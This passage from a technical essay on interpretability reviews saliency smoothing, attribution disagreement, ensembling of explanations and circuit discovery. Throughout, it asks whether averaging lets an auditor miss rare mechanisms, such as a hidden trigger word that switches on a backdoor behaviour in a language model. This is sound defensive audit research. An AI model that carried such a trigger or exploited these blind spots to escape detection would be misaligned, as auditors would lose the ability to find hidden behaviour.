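All three methods start from the same noisy gradients. If g is the gradient at one pixel in a random noisy copy, then

E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g)

SmoothGrad estimates the mean gradient E[g], VarGrad estimates the variance Var(g), and SmoothGrad-Squared estimates the mean squared gradient E[g²], which equals E[g]² + Var(g). Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient was much smaller than the mean squared gradient. For those images, most of what SmoothGrad-Squared measures is variance, which plain SmoothGrad averages away.

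Suppose pixel A has a gradient of 10 in one of 20 copies and 0 in the other 19, while pixel B has a gradient of 1 in every copy.

| Statistic | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean square | 5 | 1 |
| Variance | 4.75 | 0 |

The mean ranks B above A, and the other two reverse the order.

VarGrad also misses some evidence, because it gives pixel B a score of zero despite B's steady effect on the output. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same in every copy, so VarGrad would score every pixel zero. Neither VarGrad nor SmoothGrad-Squared can distinguish a rare strong effect from constant flicker. A pixel whose gradient alternates between +2.2 and −2.2 has a mean square and a variance of 4.84, almost the same as pixel A. The largest gradient in any copy does distinguish them, since it is 10 for pixel A and 2.2 for the flickering pixel. An analyst who has already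 computed the noisy gradients can record the mean, variance and maximum with almost no extra computation.

None of these statistics helps if the rare gradient never appears in the sample. If it occurs in one noisy copy in 20 on average, a set of 15 copies will not contain it 46% of the time, and a set of 50 will not contain it 8% of the time. "Rare" here means rare among noisy copies of one image, whereas deception in one conversation out of ten thousand is rare across different inputs. Applying the result to rare inputs is an inference.

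### How much the retraining test proves

These results could reflect how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels, rather than plain averaging destroying evidence. They ranked pixels in the unsquared maps by signed value, so those with large negative gradients came last, although they affect the score as strongly as those with large positive gradients. After the top 90% are removed, the remaining tenth have the lowest signed values and may include some of the most important pixels in the image.

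Their reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and deletes the rest, fits this explanation. With only the top 10% of pixels kept, accuracy on Birdsnap was 64.6% for plain SmoothGrad, 57.5% for a single gradient, 55.3% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 37.2% for random ranking. Both ends of the SmoothGrad ranking therefore held nearly enough information to classify the birds. This would happen if averaging found the important pixels and the signed ranking then split them between the top and the bottom. It could also happen if the positions of the remaining pixels revealed the class. Hooker and colleagues gave the reverse test less weight because it separated the methods less clearly.

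But the sign can't explain the whole pattern. Squaring a single gradient gives the same ranking as taking its absolute value, and this made the single-estimate methods only slightly better than random. The large gain came from squaring many noisy estimates before averaging them, which kept positive and negative values from cancelling.

Retraining raises a further problem, which Hooker and colleagues discuss. The maps come from the original network, but accuracy is measured on the retrained one. If accuracy holds up after pixels are deleted, the original network may not have used those pixels, or it may have relied on them while the new one learned to use others that carry the same information. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly interchangeable, so a retrained network can recover more information after scattered deletions than after the loss of a whole object. Deletions based on SmoothGrad-Squared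 and VarGrad maps tended to remove whole objects, which may explain part of these methods' advantage.

The test also averages over the dataset. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, so a cue that decides one image in 10,000 affects five of them, or 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.13 points for random ranking over five training runs, so a map could miss every such cue without visibly changing its result.

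### Stability across networks and fidelity to one

Ye and Farnia measure two effects of Gaussian smoothing. Their stability error is the amount by which a map can be expected to change, in the worst case, when one example in the training data changes and the developer retrains the network. Their fidelity error is the expected distance between the smoothed map and the unsmoothed map of the same network. They prove an upper limit for each:

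- The limit on stability error is proportional to σ^(−1/(βc+1)), where β describes how sharply the training loss curves and c sets the size of the training steps.
- The limit on fidelity error is Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the sizes of the network's weights.

If βc is 1, doubling the noise level σ lowers the upper bound on stability error by 29% and doubles the upper bound on fidelity error. The true errors may behave differently below these bounds. The stability bound also goes to infinity as σ approaches zero, so smoothing improves it only once σ is large enough. The proof of the fidelity bound assumes that the slope of the activation function changes gradually, which is not true of ReLU.

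Experiments supported the general pattern in ReLU networks. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps for the same test pictures. They smoothed the maps using 100 noisy copies of each picture, with σ at 15% of the pixel range. Smoothing raised the maps' average score on a standard index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, from 0.163 to 0.227. They also compared the 500 brightest pixels in each map. The share of pixels in either set that appeared in both rose from 0.061 to 0.122, or from about 57 shared pixels to 109, where chance would give about five.

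The overlap of the brightest pixels also rose in every comparison between different training recipes and network designs. Visual similarity rose too, with a few exceptions. For example, smoothing the Integrated Gradients maps of two newer designs, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, lowered it from 0.268 to 0.242.

To trace the trade-off, they divided the ImageNet training data into ten parts and trained a separate network on each. For each noise level σ, they defined bias as the distance between each network's smoothed map and its raw map, and variance as the spread of the ten smoothed maps around their average. As σ rose from zero to 30% of the pixel range, bias increased and variance decreased for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

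The variance in this experiment is between trained models. An auditor deciding whether to approve one network may be looking for the ways it differs from the other nine, and those differences are not errors in its attribution map.

Suppose one of the ten networks learned from its share of the data that a watermark indicates a certain class. Its raw map would differ from the other nine at the watermark, and this difference would make the method look less stable. SmoothGrad averages gradients from that network alone, so it doesn't remove the watermark just because the other maps lack it. If the gradient there stays large when the pixels change a little, the watermark remains visible after smoothing. It fades only if its gradient appears and disappears, or changes sign, from one noisy copy to the next.

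Averaging maps across networks would be worse for the auditor. Ye and Farnia describe how Woerl and colleagues train several networks and combine their maps to remove the effects of random initialization. If only one of ten networks used the watermark, a plain average would cut the watermark's score to a tenth, even if its effect in that network were steady.

### When the raw gradient is the wrong standard

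Fidelity error treats every departure from the raw gradient as a loss, which is fair only if the raw gradient describes the network well. Sarpong and Commey point out that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, if the score is flat around the input. For example, the score f(x) = min(x, 1) has a raw gradient of 0 at x = 1.2, although setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. With σ = 0.2, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16. All of that 0.16 is error by Ye and Farnia's definition, but an auditor would prefer it to 0 because it reveals a feature that the raw map misses.

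Smoothing can expose real dependence as well as conceal it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) suggests that, with SmoothGrad and related methods, meaningful directions may emerge more clearly from local averages than from the gradient at a single point. SmoothGrad also passes a basic check of whether a map depends on the network. According to Sarpong and Commey, replacing the network's weights with random values substantially changes SmoothGrad's maps. Guided backpropagation fails this check because its maps look much the same after the replacement. Passing rules out a clear map that is unrelated to the network's weights, but it doesn't show that every important pixel survives the averaging.

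### Adaptive noise, smoother networks and guarantees

SmoothGrad adds the same level of noise to every pixel, which can push dark and bright pixels outside the valid range. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, sampled 1,000 ImageNet pictures at a noise level of 20% and found that 12.6% of the noisy pixel values were out of range. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, scales the noise to each pixel's distance from the nearer limit, and at the setting they recommend, the standard deviation is that distance divided by about 2.24. A mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22% of the range, a pixel one-tenth of the range from a limit gets 4.5%, and a fully black or white pixel gets none.

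This removes an artefact, since gradients at impossible pixel values reveal little about how the network treats real images. It is less clear whether it also preserves evidence. Zhou and colleagues report that AdaptGrad's maps were sparser than SmoothGrad's in nearly all comparisons. On VGG16, an older image classifier, the sparseness score was 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the raw gradient. But a sparse map can be wrong, and Zhou and colleagues accept that such scores measure explanation quality only indirectly.

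Developers can instead make the network smoother, so that its raw gradient needs less cleaning. Mehrpanah and colleagues do this by rounding off ReLU. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. This training made the maps sparser, but they sometimes left out relevant regions and were less stable by one of the paper's two measures. Adding Gaussian smoothing to the network's internal feature maps during training restored the stability and brought back relevant structure, while keeping the maps sparse and faithful. People also rated the resulting explanations as more sufficient and trustworthy.

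Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, offer a mathematical guarantee, though for a different kind of stability. They call an explanation stable if the features it selects produce a certain prediction and adding further features doesn't change that prediction. To achieve a limited form of this, they replace a classifier h with an average over masked inputs,

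f(x) = E[h(x ⊙ s)]

where the random mask s keeps each feature with probability λ and sets it to zero otherwise. Adding one feature can then change the probability of any class by at most λ, because the classifier sees that feature in only a fraction λ of the masks. If the top class leads the runner-up by a gap G, the prediction is safe against the addition of up to G/(2λ) features.

With a gap of 0.8 and λ = 1/8, the limit is 3.2, so adding three features cannot change the prediction. With λ = 1/2, the limit is 0.8, which is too low to guarantee anything. In their image experiments, Xue and colleagues divided each picture into 64 patches and used 64 masks chosen to give the average without sampling error. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, more for ResNet-50 than for the transformers they tested.

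Heavy masking also weakens any computation that needs several features together. With independent masks and λ = 1/8, three particular patches appear together in only one mask in 512. If the developer deploys f, the explanation matches the deployed classifier, so this loss does not mislead anyone. If the developer deploys h and an auditor examines f, the guarantee does not cover the deployed classifier, which may still respond to those three patches.

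## What is lost when disagreeing attribution methods are combined?

Different attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named and measured this problem. Combining the methods gives the analyst a single answer, but it can hide a real effect that only one method detected.

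### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. All but one thought it pointless to compare raw scores across methods. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input and reports its coefficients, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. The data scientists instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

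From these answers Krishna and colleagues derived six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, in two explanations of the same prediction:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that appears in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both.
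- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The remaining two apply to any features the analyst chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two explanations' orderings of those features, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Some of these measures are strict. Suppose one explanation of a refused loan ranks debt, income and age in that order, and another ranks income, age and debt. Feature agreement is 1, but rank agreement is 0, because moving debt from top to bottom moves the other two up one place. Krishna and colleagues also tried less strict versions, which showed slightly less disagreement.

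The version of the paper published in 2024 compares LIME, KernelSHAP (an approximation of SHAP), the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. It applies them to models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-18, using risk scores for 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), 1,000 German loan applications, news sentences and ImageNet photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. On the news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs, where random orderings would give about 0.02. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

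Feature agreement on COMPAS is less informative because the dataset has only seven features and the comparison used the top five. Two random top-five lists would share 71% of their entries on average, and always at least 60%.

Little of this disagreement comes from estimator noise. For sampling-based methods, Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

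### How practitioners chose

In a separate study, 25 researchers and data scientists each saw five pairs of COMPAS explanations that Krishna and colleagues had picked because the explanations in each pair disagreed strongly. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on, if either. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0%.

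Participants' reasons for choosing one method over another had little to do with the particular prediction. In 33% of cases they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in 23% because they considered LIME and SHAP better suited to tabular data. In another 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which works against surprising findings. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. An auditor would want to investigate that result even if it looked odd beside the other explanation.

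Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% (12) of the 14 respondents who said they encountered such disagreements in practice either resolved them with ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them.

### Different questions, different answers

Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are exactly right, because they can measure different things. Suppose a model's score is 2a + 0.5b, and the input has a = 0.1 and b = 4. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, which is 2 for a and 0.5 for b. Gradient × input measures how much each feature contributes to the score, which is 0.2 for a and 2 for b, so the ranking is reversed. Averaging the two methods gives 1.1 for a and 1.25 for b, which makes the features look about equally important, although they are far apart on both measures.

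Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to the network f near the input x. Each method chooses g to minimize

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures how far g is from f on the changed input. The methods differ only in the changes they consider, which define the neighbourhood, and in the loss ℓ.

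| Method | Neighbourhood | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Immediately around the input | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | Slope |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled down very slightly | Slope |
| Integrated Gradients | Every scaling from zero up to the input | Slope |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Copies with random sets of features masked, weighted differently by each method | Output |

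The pattern of agreement Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data fits this account. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed.

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation of a non-linear network is accurate everywhere. If an explanation g is accurate over one neighbourhood, its largest error over some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the network f and the closest linear model. That distance is zero if the network is linear, and large if it is strongly non-linear.

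The choice of neighbourhood can change the attribution a great deal. In the earlier example of the score min(x, 1) at x = 1.2, the gradient was 0 and SmoothGrad gave 0.16, but Integrated Gradients gives 1 if its path starts from 0. If the path starts from 1, Integrated Gradients also gives 0, because the score doesn't change between 1 and 1.2.

Methods based on Shapley values also need a definition of an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing the feature with reference values from averaging over cases that have the same values for the features still present. The two approaches give the same scores only when the features are independent. Suppose a lending model uses income and ignores postcode, but people in some postcodes earn more. Replacement gives postcode a score of zero, while matching gives it a nonzero score because postcode helps predict income.

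Error also causes some of the disagreement between attribution methods. Han and colleagues know of no LIME implementation that checks its linear model on held-out samples, so LIME can overfit when it uses few altered copies of the input.

### What averaging guarantees

Suppose M methods do estimate the same quantity t, and method i gives the score a_i. Let ā be their average. Each error splits into two parts:

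a_i − t = (a_i − ā) + (ā − t)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the methods removes the cross term, because the deviations a_i − ā add up to zero. This leaves

(1/M) Σ(a_i − t)² = (ā − t)² + (1/M) Σ(a_i − ā)²

and therefore

(ā − t)² = (1/M) Σ(a_i − t)² − (1/M) Σ(a_i − ā)²

The squared error of the methods' average equals the mean of their squared errors minus their variance around that average. This identity, called the ambiguity decomposition, holds for every prediction, even if the methods share the same mistakes. It also holds for a weighted average if the weights are positive, add up to one, and are used to compute the other two terms as well.

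The spread can't be negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the methods' mean squared error. This is a good reason to average when the analyst doesn't know which method to trust. But the best method can still be more accurate than the average. The average can beat every method only if some scores are too high and others too low. If the true value is 0.55, for example, scores of 0.40 and 0.70 average to exactly 0.55. If both scores are too low, the higher one is closer to the true value than the average is.

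### One method against three

Suppose a trigger word switches on a hidden behaviour in a language model. Three attribution methods give the word a score of 0.02 and a fourth gives it 0.60. The mean is 0.165 and the median is 0.02. An auditor who inspects only words that score above 0.25 would skip this one whether they used the mean or the median.

The fourth method could well be right. If the model's response is already saturated, as in the min(x, 1) example, the gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient × input can all be close to zero, while deleting the word could still lower the score by 0.60. Those three methods all measure the effect of small changes to the input, so their low scores would together count as only one piece of evidence.

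The fourth method could also be wrong. Deleting a word, like blanking out pixels, can lower the score simply because the result looks unnatural. The word's true effect might then be 0.02, and taking the median would remove the error completely.

| Squared error | True effect 0.60 | True effect 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the four methods | 0.252 | 0.084 |
| Spread of the four scores | 0.063 | 0.063 |
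| Average score (0.165) | 0.189 | 0.021 |
| Median score (0.02) | 0.336 | 0 |
| Fourth method (0.60) | 0 | 0.336 |

The four scores and their spread are the same in both columns, so no rule that uses only these scores can tell the cases apart. The auditor might be able to tell them apart by replacing the word with ordinary alternatives that keep the sentence natural, and by inserting it into unrelated sentences to see whether the behaviour follows the word.

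### Weighting methods by agreement

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) combines attribution methods by giving more weight to those that agree with the others. It converts each method's scores into ranks, then averages the ranks, weighting each method by its average agreement with the rest. To measure agreement between two methods, it finds the five examples whose explanations are most similar to the current one under the first method, then checks whether they are also similar under the second.

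A method that disagrees with all the others therefore gets less weight. If similar weighting gave the fourth method in the trigger example half the weight of each of the others, the combined score would fall from 0.165 to 0.103. This drop is an improvement if the fourth method is wrong, but it loses more of the real signal if that method is right.

Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE on eight public datasets with LIME, two versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MAPLE. They used the combined ranks to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts each case from the five most similar ones, and measured how well the model predicted. For explanations of individual predictions, AGREE did better than a plain average of ranks on six datasets, equally well on one and slightly worse on one.

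AGREE tied with the best single method on three datasets and did worse on five. On a dataset of wines, it reached an accuracy of 0.83, the same as with no weighting, while two single methods reached 0.94. The wine accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 18, so that gap may be only two wines. When Pirie and colleagues replaced the neighbour comparison with simpler measures, including feature agreement and rank correlation, some combinations beat the best single method on three of the datasets. The best single method also varied between datasets, and an analyst would not know in advance which to pick.

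The nearest-neighbour test favours attributions that give large scores to features that help predict the right answer, whether or not the network uses them. An attribution that correctly gave a large score to a hidden trigger would do no better on this test, and could do worse.

### Voting on image explanations

Xu, Anguita and colleagues combined ten attribution methods on photographs and medical images in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (ESANN, April 2026). They divided each image into patches and looked for the 20 most important. They tried plain averaging and four voting rules, including the Borda count, which gives each patch points based on its rank under each method.

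The theory behind these rules treats each ranking π as a noisy copy of one true ranking π*:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*))

In the formula, d is the distance between the two rankings, and a larger γ means less noise. The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues used the combined ranking instead. In the filtered version of each rule, they kept only the smallest set of top explanations whose distances from the combined ranking fitted the formula.

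They then masked the chosen patches and measured how well the classifier still performed. A lower score means that the patches mattered more.

| ResNet-18 after masking | ImageNet | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count, all methods | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count, filtered | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Plain averaging did worse than the best single method on both datasets, and filtered voting did better. But on a score based on whether individual predictions changed, where lower is again better, the best single method did better on ImageNet (0.34) than the filtered Borda count (0.37).

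Filtering changes which methods are combined as well as how well they fit the noise formula, so some of the gain may come from leaving out poor methods. The formula also assumes a single true ranking. If one method differs because it measures something else, its distance from the consensus will look like noise, and the filter may discard it. Neither this study nor the AGREE study planted a trigger to test whether it would still show up after the methods were combined.

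Two other proposals change the goal. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) judges combinations partly by robustness, meaning that almost identical inputs should receive similar attributions. This suits most inputs, but not those where adding a single trigger word changes what the model computes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets a developer control the amount of disagreement when training the model. This may be useful during development, but an auditor has to explain the model as it is.

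### Faithfulness metrics also disagree

A reliable measure of faithfulness would settle whether the one method or the other three were right. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three such measures on five datasets and found little agreement in how they ranked explanations. One experiment started with explanations known to be correct and shuffled a growing share of them. Only one metric's scores worsened steadily, as they should have. That metric disturbs features in order of importance and tracks how much the model's performance drops.

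Another metric measures how much the output changes when the top k features change. On a spam dataset, it ranked one baseline for Integrated Gradients best for k up to 11, another for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k. With one way of changing the features, it also ranked random scores above one of the real explanations. The remaining metric gives higher scores to explanations that resemble the others, and Barr and colleagues warn that it will probably select a poor one if most of the candidates are poor. Weighting explanations by agreement carries the same risk.

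Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that metrics can also conflict because they test different claims. Sufficiency measures how far a classifier's score falls when only the selected words remain, so lower is better, while comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those words are deleted, so higher is better.

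| Selected word | Score with only that word | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| truly | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

"Superb" scores higher on sufficiency because it supports the prediction well by itself, but "truly" scores higher on comprehensiveness because "excellent" can replace "superb". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of an explanation should determine the test. When US lenders refuse credit, for example, official guidance forbids them to leave out any principal reason, so an omission matters more there than in a rough summary.

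There is some evidence in favour of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes work by Chan and colleagues in which these two metrics were better than others at telling real explanations from random ones. That is a useful minimum, but choosing between two plausible explanations is harder. The problem also extends beyond attribution. Scores for circuits depend heavily on the experimental set-up, according to *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) found that two faithfulness metrics for language models' written explanations disagreed on about 48% of cases in a question-answering dataset, averaged over four models.

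Many faithfulness metrics also use averages, which can hide an error on a single word. Infidelity, one of the metrics Shanklin and colleagues examine, is the mean squared difference between the change an attribution predicts and the change that occurs, so lower is better. Suppose each test deletes one random word from a text of 100. An attribution that gives the trigger 0.02 instead of 0.60, and is exact for the other 99 words, has an infidelity of 0.58²/100, or 0.0034. An attribution that is wrong by 0.06 on every word has an infidelity of 0.0036, so the attribution that misses the trigger scores better. Ranking the two by their largest error, 0.58 against 0.06, would reverse the order.

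## Do circuits averaged over many prompts hide mechanisms used on only a few?

Researchers also average when they search for a circuit, but here they average one method's scores over many prompts. If only a few of the prompts rely on a component, the average can make that component look unimportant.

### From patching to a circuit

A standard test task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and on an altered prompt in which a third name replaces the second "John". Activation patching then reruns the original prompt with one component or connection set to its value from the altered prompt. The score S(e, x, x′) is how much this changes an output measure, such as how much more likely the model is to output "Mary" than "John".

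The score for the whole task is the average over n prompts:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, x_i, x_i′)

The researcher ranks the connections by the absolute value of this average and keeps the highest. Effects of opposite sign still cancel, because the researcher averages before taking the absolute value.

Exact patching takes two runs for each connection and prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every connection's score from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the altered prompt and the original. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, recommends treating rankings based on such estimates as proposals and checking the retained connections by intervention. That check can identify retained connections that don't belong in the circuit,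 but it can't recover connections that the ranking dropped.

### A component that matters on 2% of prompts

Suppose component A has an effect of 1.0 on 20 of 1,000 prompts and no effect on the rest, while component B has an effect of 0.05 on every prompt. A's average effect is 20 × 1.0/1,000, or 0.02, and B's is 0.05. If the circuit can include only one of them, a researcher who ranks components by average effect keeps B.

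The usual test of a circuit would not reveal the loss. Researchers switch off everything outside the circuit and divide the circuit's average output measure by the full model's to get its faithfulness. If the measure is 1.0 on every prompt in the full model, and leaving out A reduces it to 0 on the 20 affected prompts, the circuit still has a faithfulness of 0.98. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) write in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that researchers generally aim for at least 0.8. Leaving out B instead would give 0.95, so by this test B is the better component to keep.

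Whether A is included also depends on the size of the circuit. Rai and colleagues keep the top 5% of connections, about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for indirect object identification in the same model had about 20 connections or fewer. A might easily be included in the larger circuit but left out of the smaller one.

### How much circuits change between samples

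Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B on indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and naming a later year. For each model and task, they resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and searched for a circuit each time.

Méloux and colleagues found that the average overlap between circuits, measured as shared connections divided by combined connections, was 0.561 under resampling and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. These averages cover different sets of experiments, because they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On the five combinations of model and task with both results, the averages are further apart, at 0.43 under resampling and 0.80 under paraphrase. But the circuits' errors also differed greatly. For Llama on the name task, the circuits' outputs differed from the model's on 66% of prompts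 under resampling and 16% under paraphrase. This suggests that the two sets of prompts differed in more than their wording.

High overlap can also be uninformative. GPT-2 small reached a perfect overlap of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, but its circuit had only one connection in nearly every configuration Méloux and colleagues tried.

A component like A would contribute to the instability even if the researcher measured it exactly. Its standard deviation across prompts is 0.14, seven times its mean, while the exact scores in GPT-2 small typically had a standard deviation of about half the mean. Suppose the dataset has 100 prompts and A matters on two of them. About 13% of resampled datasets would contain neither of those prompts, and A would outrank B in fewer than 2% of all resampled datasets. A researcher who kept only the connections found in most resamples would therefore drop A.

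The 0.086 overlap mentioned earlier came from changing the patching method as well as replacing the sum with the median. Other results from the same experiments isolate the effect of the median:

| Model and task | Connections using the sum | Connections using the median | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, names | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Llama, names | 7 | 11 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Llama Instruct, agreement | 25 | 21 | 21 | 0.84 |
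| Llama, agreement | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

On the agreement task, the median removed a few connections and added none. This would happen if the removed connections mattered on fewer than half of the prompts, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The low overlaps on the name task are harder to interpret because neither the sum nor the median found a good circuit. All four of those Llama circuits disagreed with the model on about two-thirds of prompts.

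### What a penalty on variance would do

Méloux and colleagues propose penalizing variable connections and replacing the plain average with shrinkage or robust statistics, but they don't test these proposals or give formulas for them. The table shows the results of applying simple versions to A and B. The penalty subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation from the mean. The shrinkage rule multiplies each mean by τ²/(τ² + v), where v is the squared standard error of the mean over 100 prompts and τ, the assumed spread of true scores, is 0.01.

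| Rule | A: 1.0 on 2% of prompts | B: 0.05 on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Mean with variance penalty | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Shrinkage | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Mean after trimming 5% from each end | 0 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mean square | 0.02 | 0.0025 |

All four proposed rules put A further behind, and only the mean square puts A ahead. The effect of shrinkage weakens as the researcher adds prompts, because the standard error falls. With 1,000 prompts, A's shrunken score rises to 0.017. The penalty, trimming and the median disadvantage A just as much however large the dataset is.

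The case for these rules is that a component with no real effect could produce the same scores as A. The standard deviation of EAP's scores is often larger than their mean, so a few large scores may well be errors. A researcher can check this by running exact patching on the 20 prompts where the component scored high, which takes only 40 runs. Penalizing the gap between approximate and exact scores would then remove the false component and keep A.

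### A better estimator

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they express the same task differently. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's match to the model varies across individual prompts.

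To reduce resampling variance, Wu and colleagues changed how the method scores each connection. EAP-IG moves the input from the altered prompt to the original in K small steps and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation:

(a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ g_k

Here a_k is the activation at step k, and g_k is the gradient of the output with respect to it. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

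Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k)

This matters when the activation changes at an uneven rate. In an example from their proof, one activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three equal stretches of the path, where the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect on the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, and CEAP gives the same score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gives 1.11. A second activation has a true effect of 1 and scores 1 under both formulas, so EAP-IG ranks the two in the wrong order.

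Wu and colleagues compared the methods on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit for each set and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits. They did this separately for each template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots for different words. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and matched the model about equally well.

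CEAP improves stability without favouring components that act on every prompt, so it doesn't further disadvantage rare mechanisms. But it can't remove the variation that comes from the model. Even with exact scores, A's average over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.0044, because the number of affected prompts varies between samples.

### Different templates, different circuits

To study the effect of rephrasing, Wu and colleagues scored 1,000 prompts individually, built a circuit for each one and compared circuits across templates. For GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, the templates split into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template for the other two tasks and for the smaller Pythia model, though most templates in the year task formed a continuum instead of separate clusters.

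Training models to have few nonzero weights did not increase the overlap between different templates' circuits. On a coding task that requires the right closing quotation mark, the average overlap was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. On another coding task, it was 0.39 in both. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, because people can express a task in an unlimited number of ways.

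They also applied a circuit from a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch" to one beginning "The teachers the parent". The difference in probability between the right and wrong verb forms fell from +0.12 in the full model to −0.22 with the circuit. They interpret this as the circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction. But everything outside the circuit keeps its value from the altered prompt, which favours the wrong form. Without the model's score on that altered prompt, it isn't clear whether the circuit pushed towards the wrong form or just failed to push towards the right one.

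*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) used a different method, which traces a circuit from a single run without patching. The resulting circuits for indirect object identification also formed clear clusters by prompt structure. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, received different signals in different clusters. Two prompts can therefore use the same head in different ways, which a score for the head alone would not show.

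### Bad scores on single prompts

A circuit that matches the model well on average can match it very badly on some prompts. Wu and colleagues still got extreme scores when they found a separate circuit for each prompt from that prompt alone, so losing components through averaging doesn't seem to explain them.

They trace these scores to the way researchers measure unfaithfulness:

U = |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|

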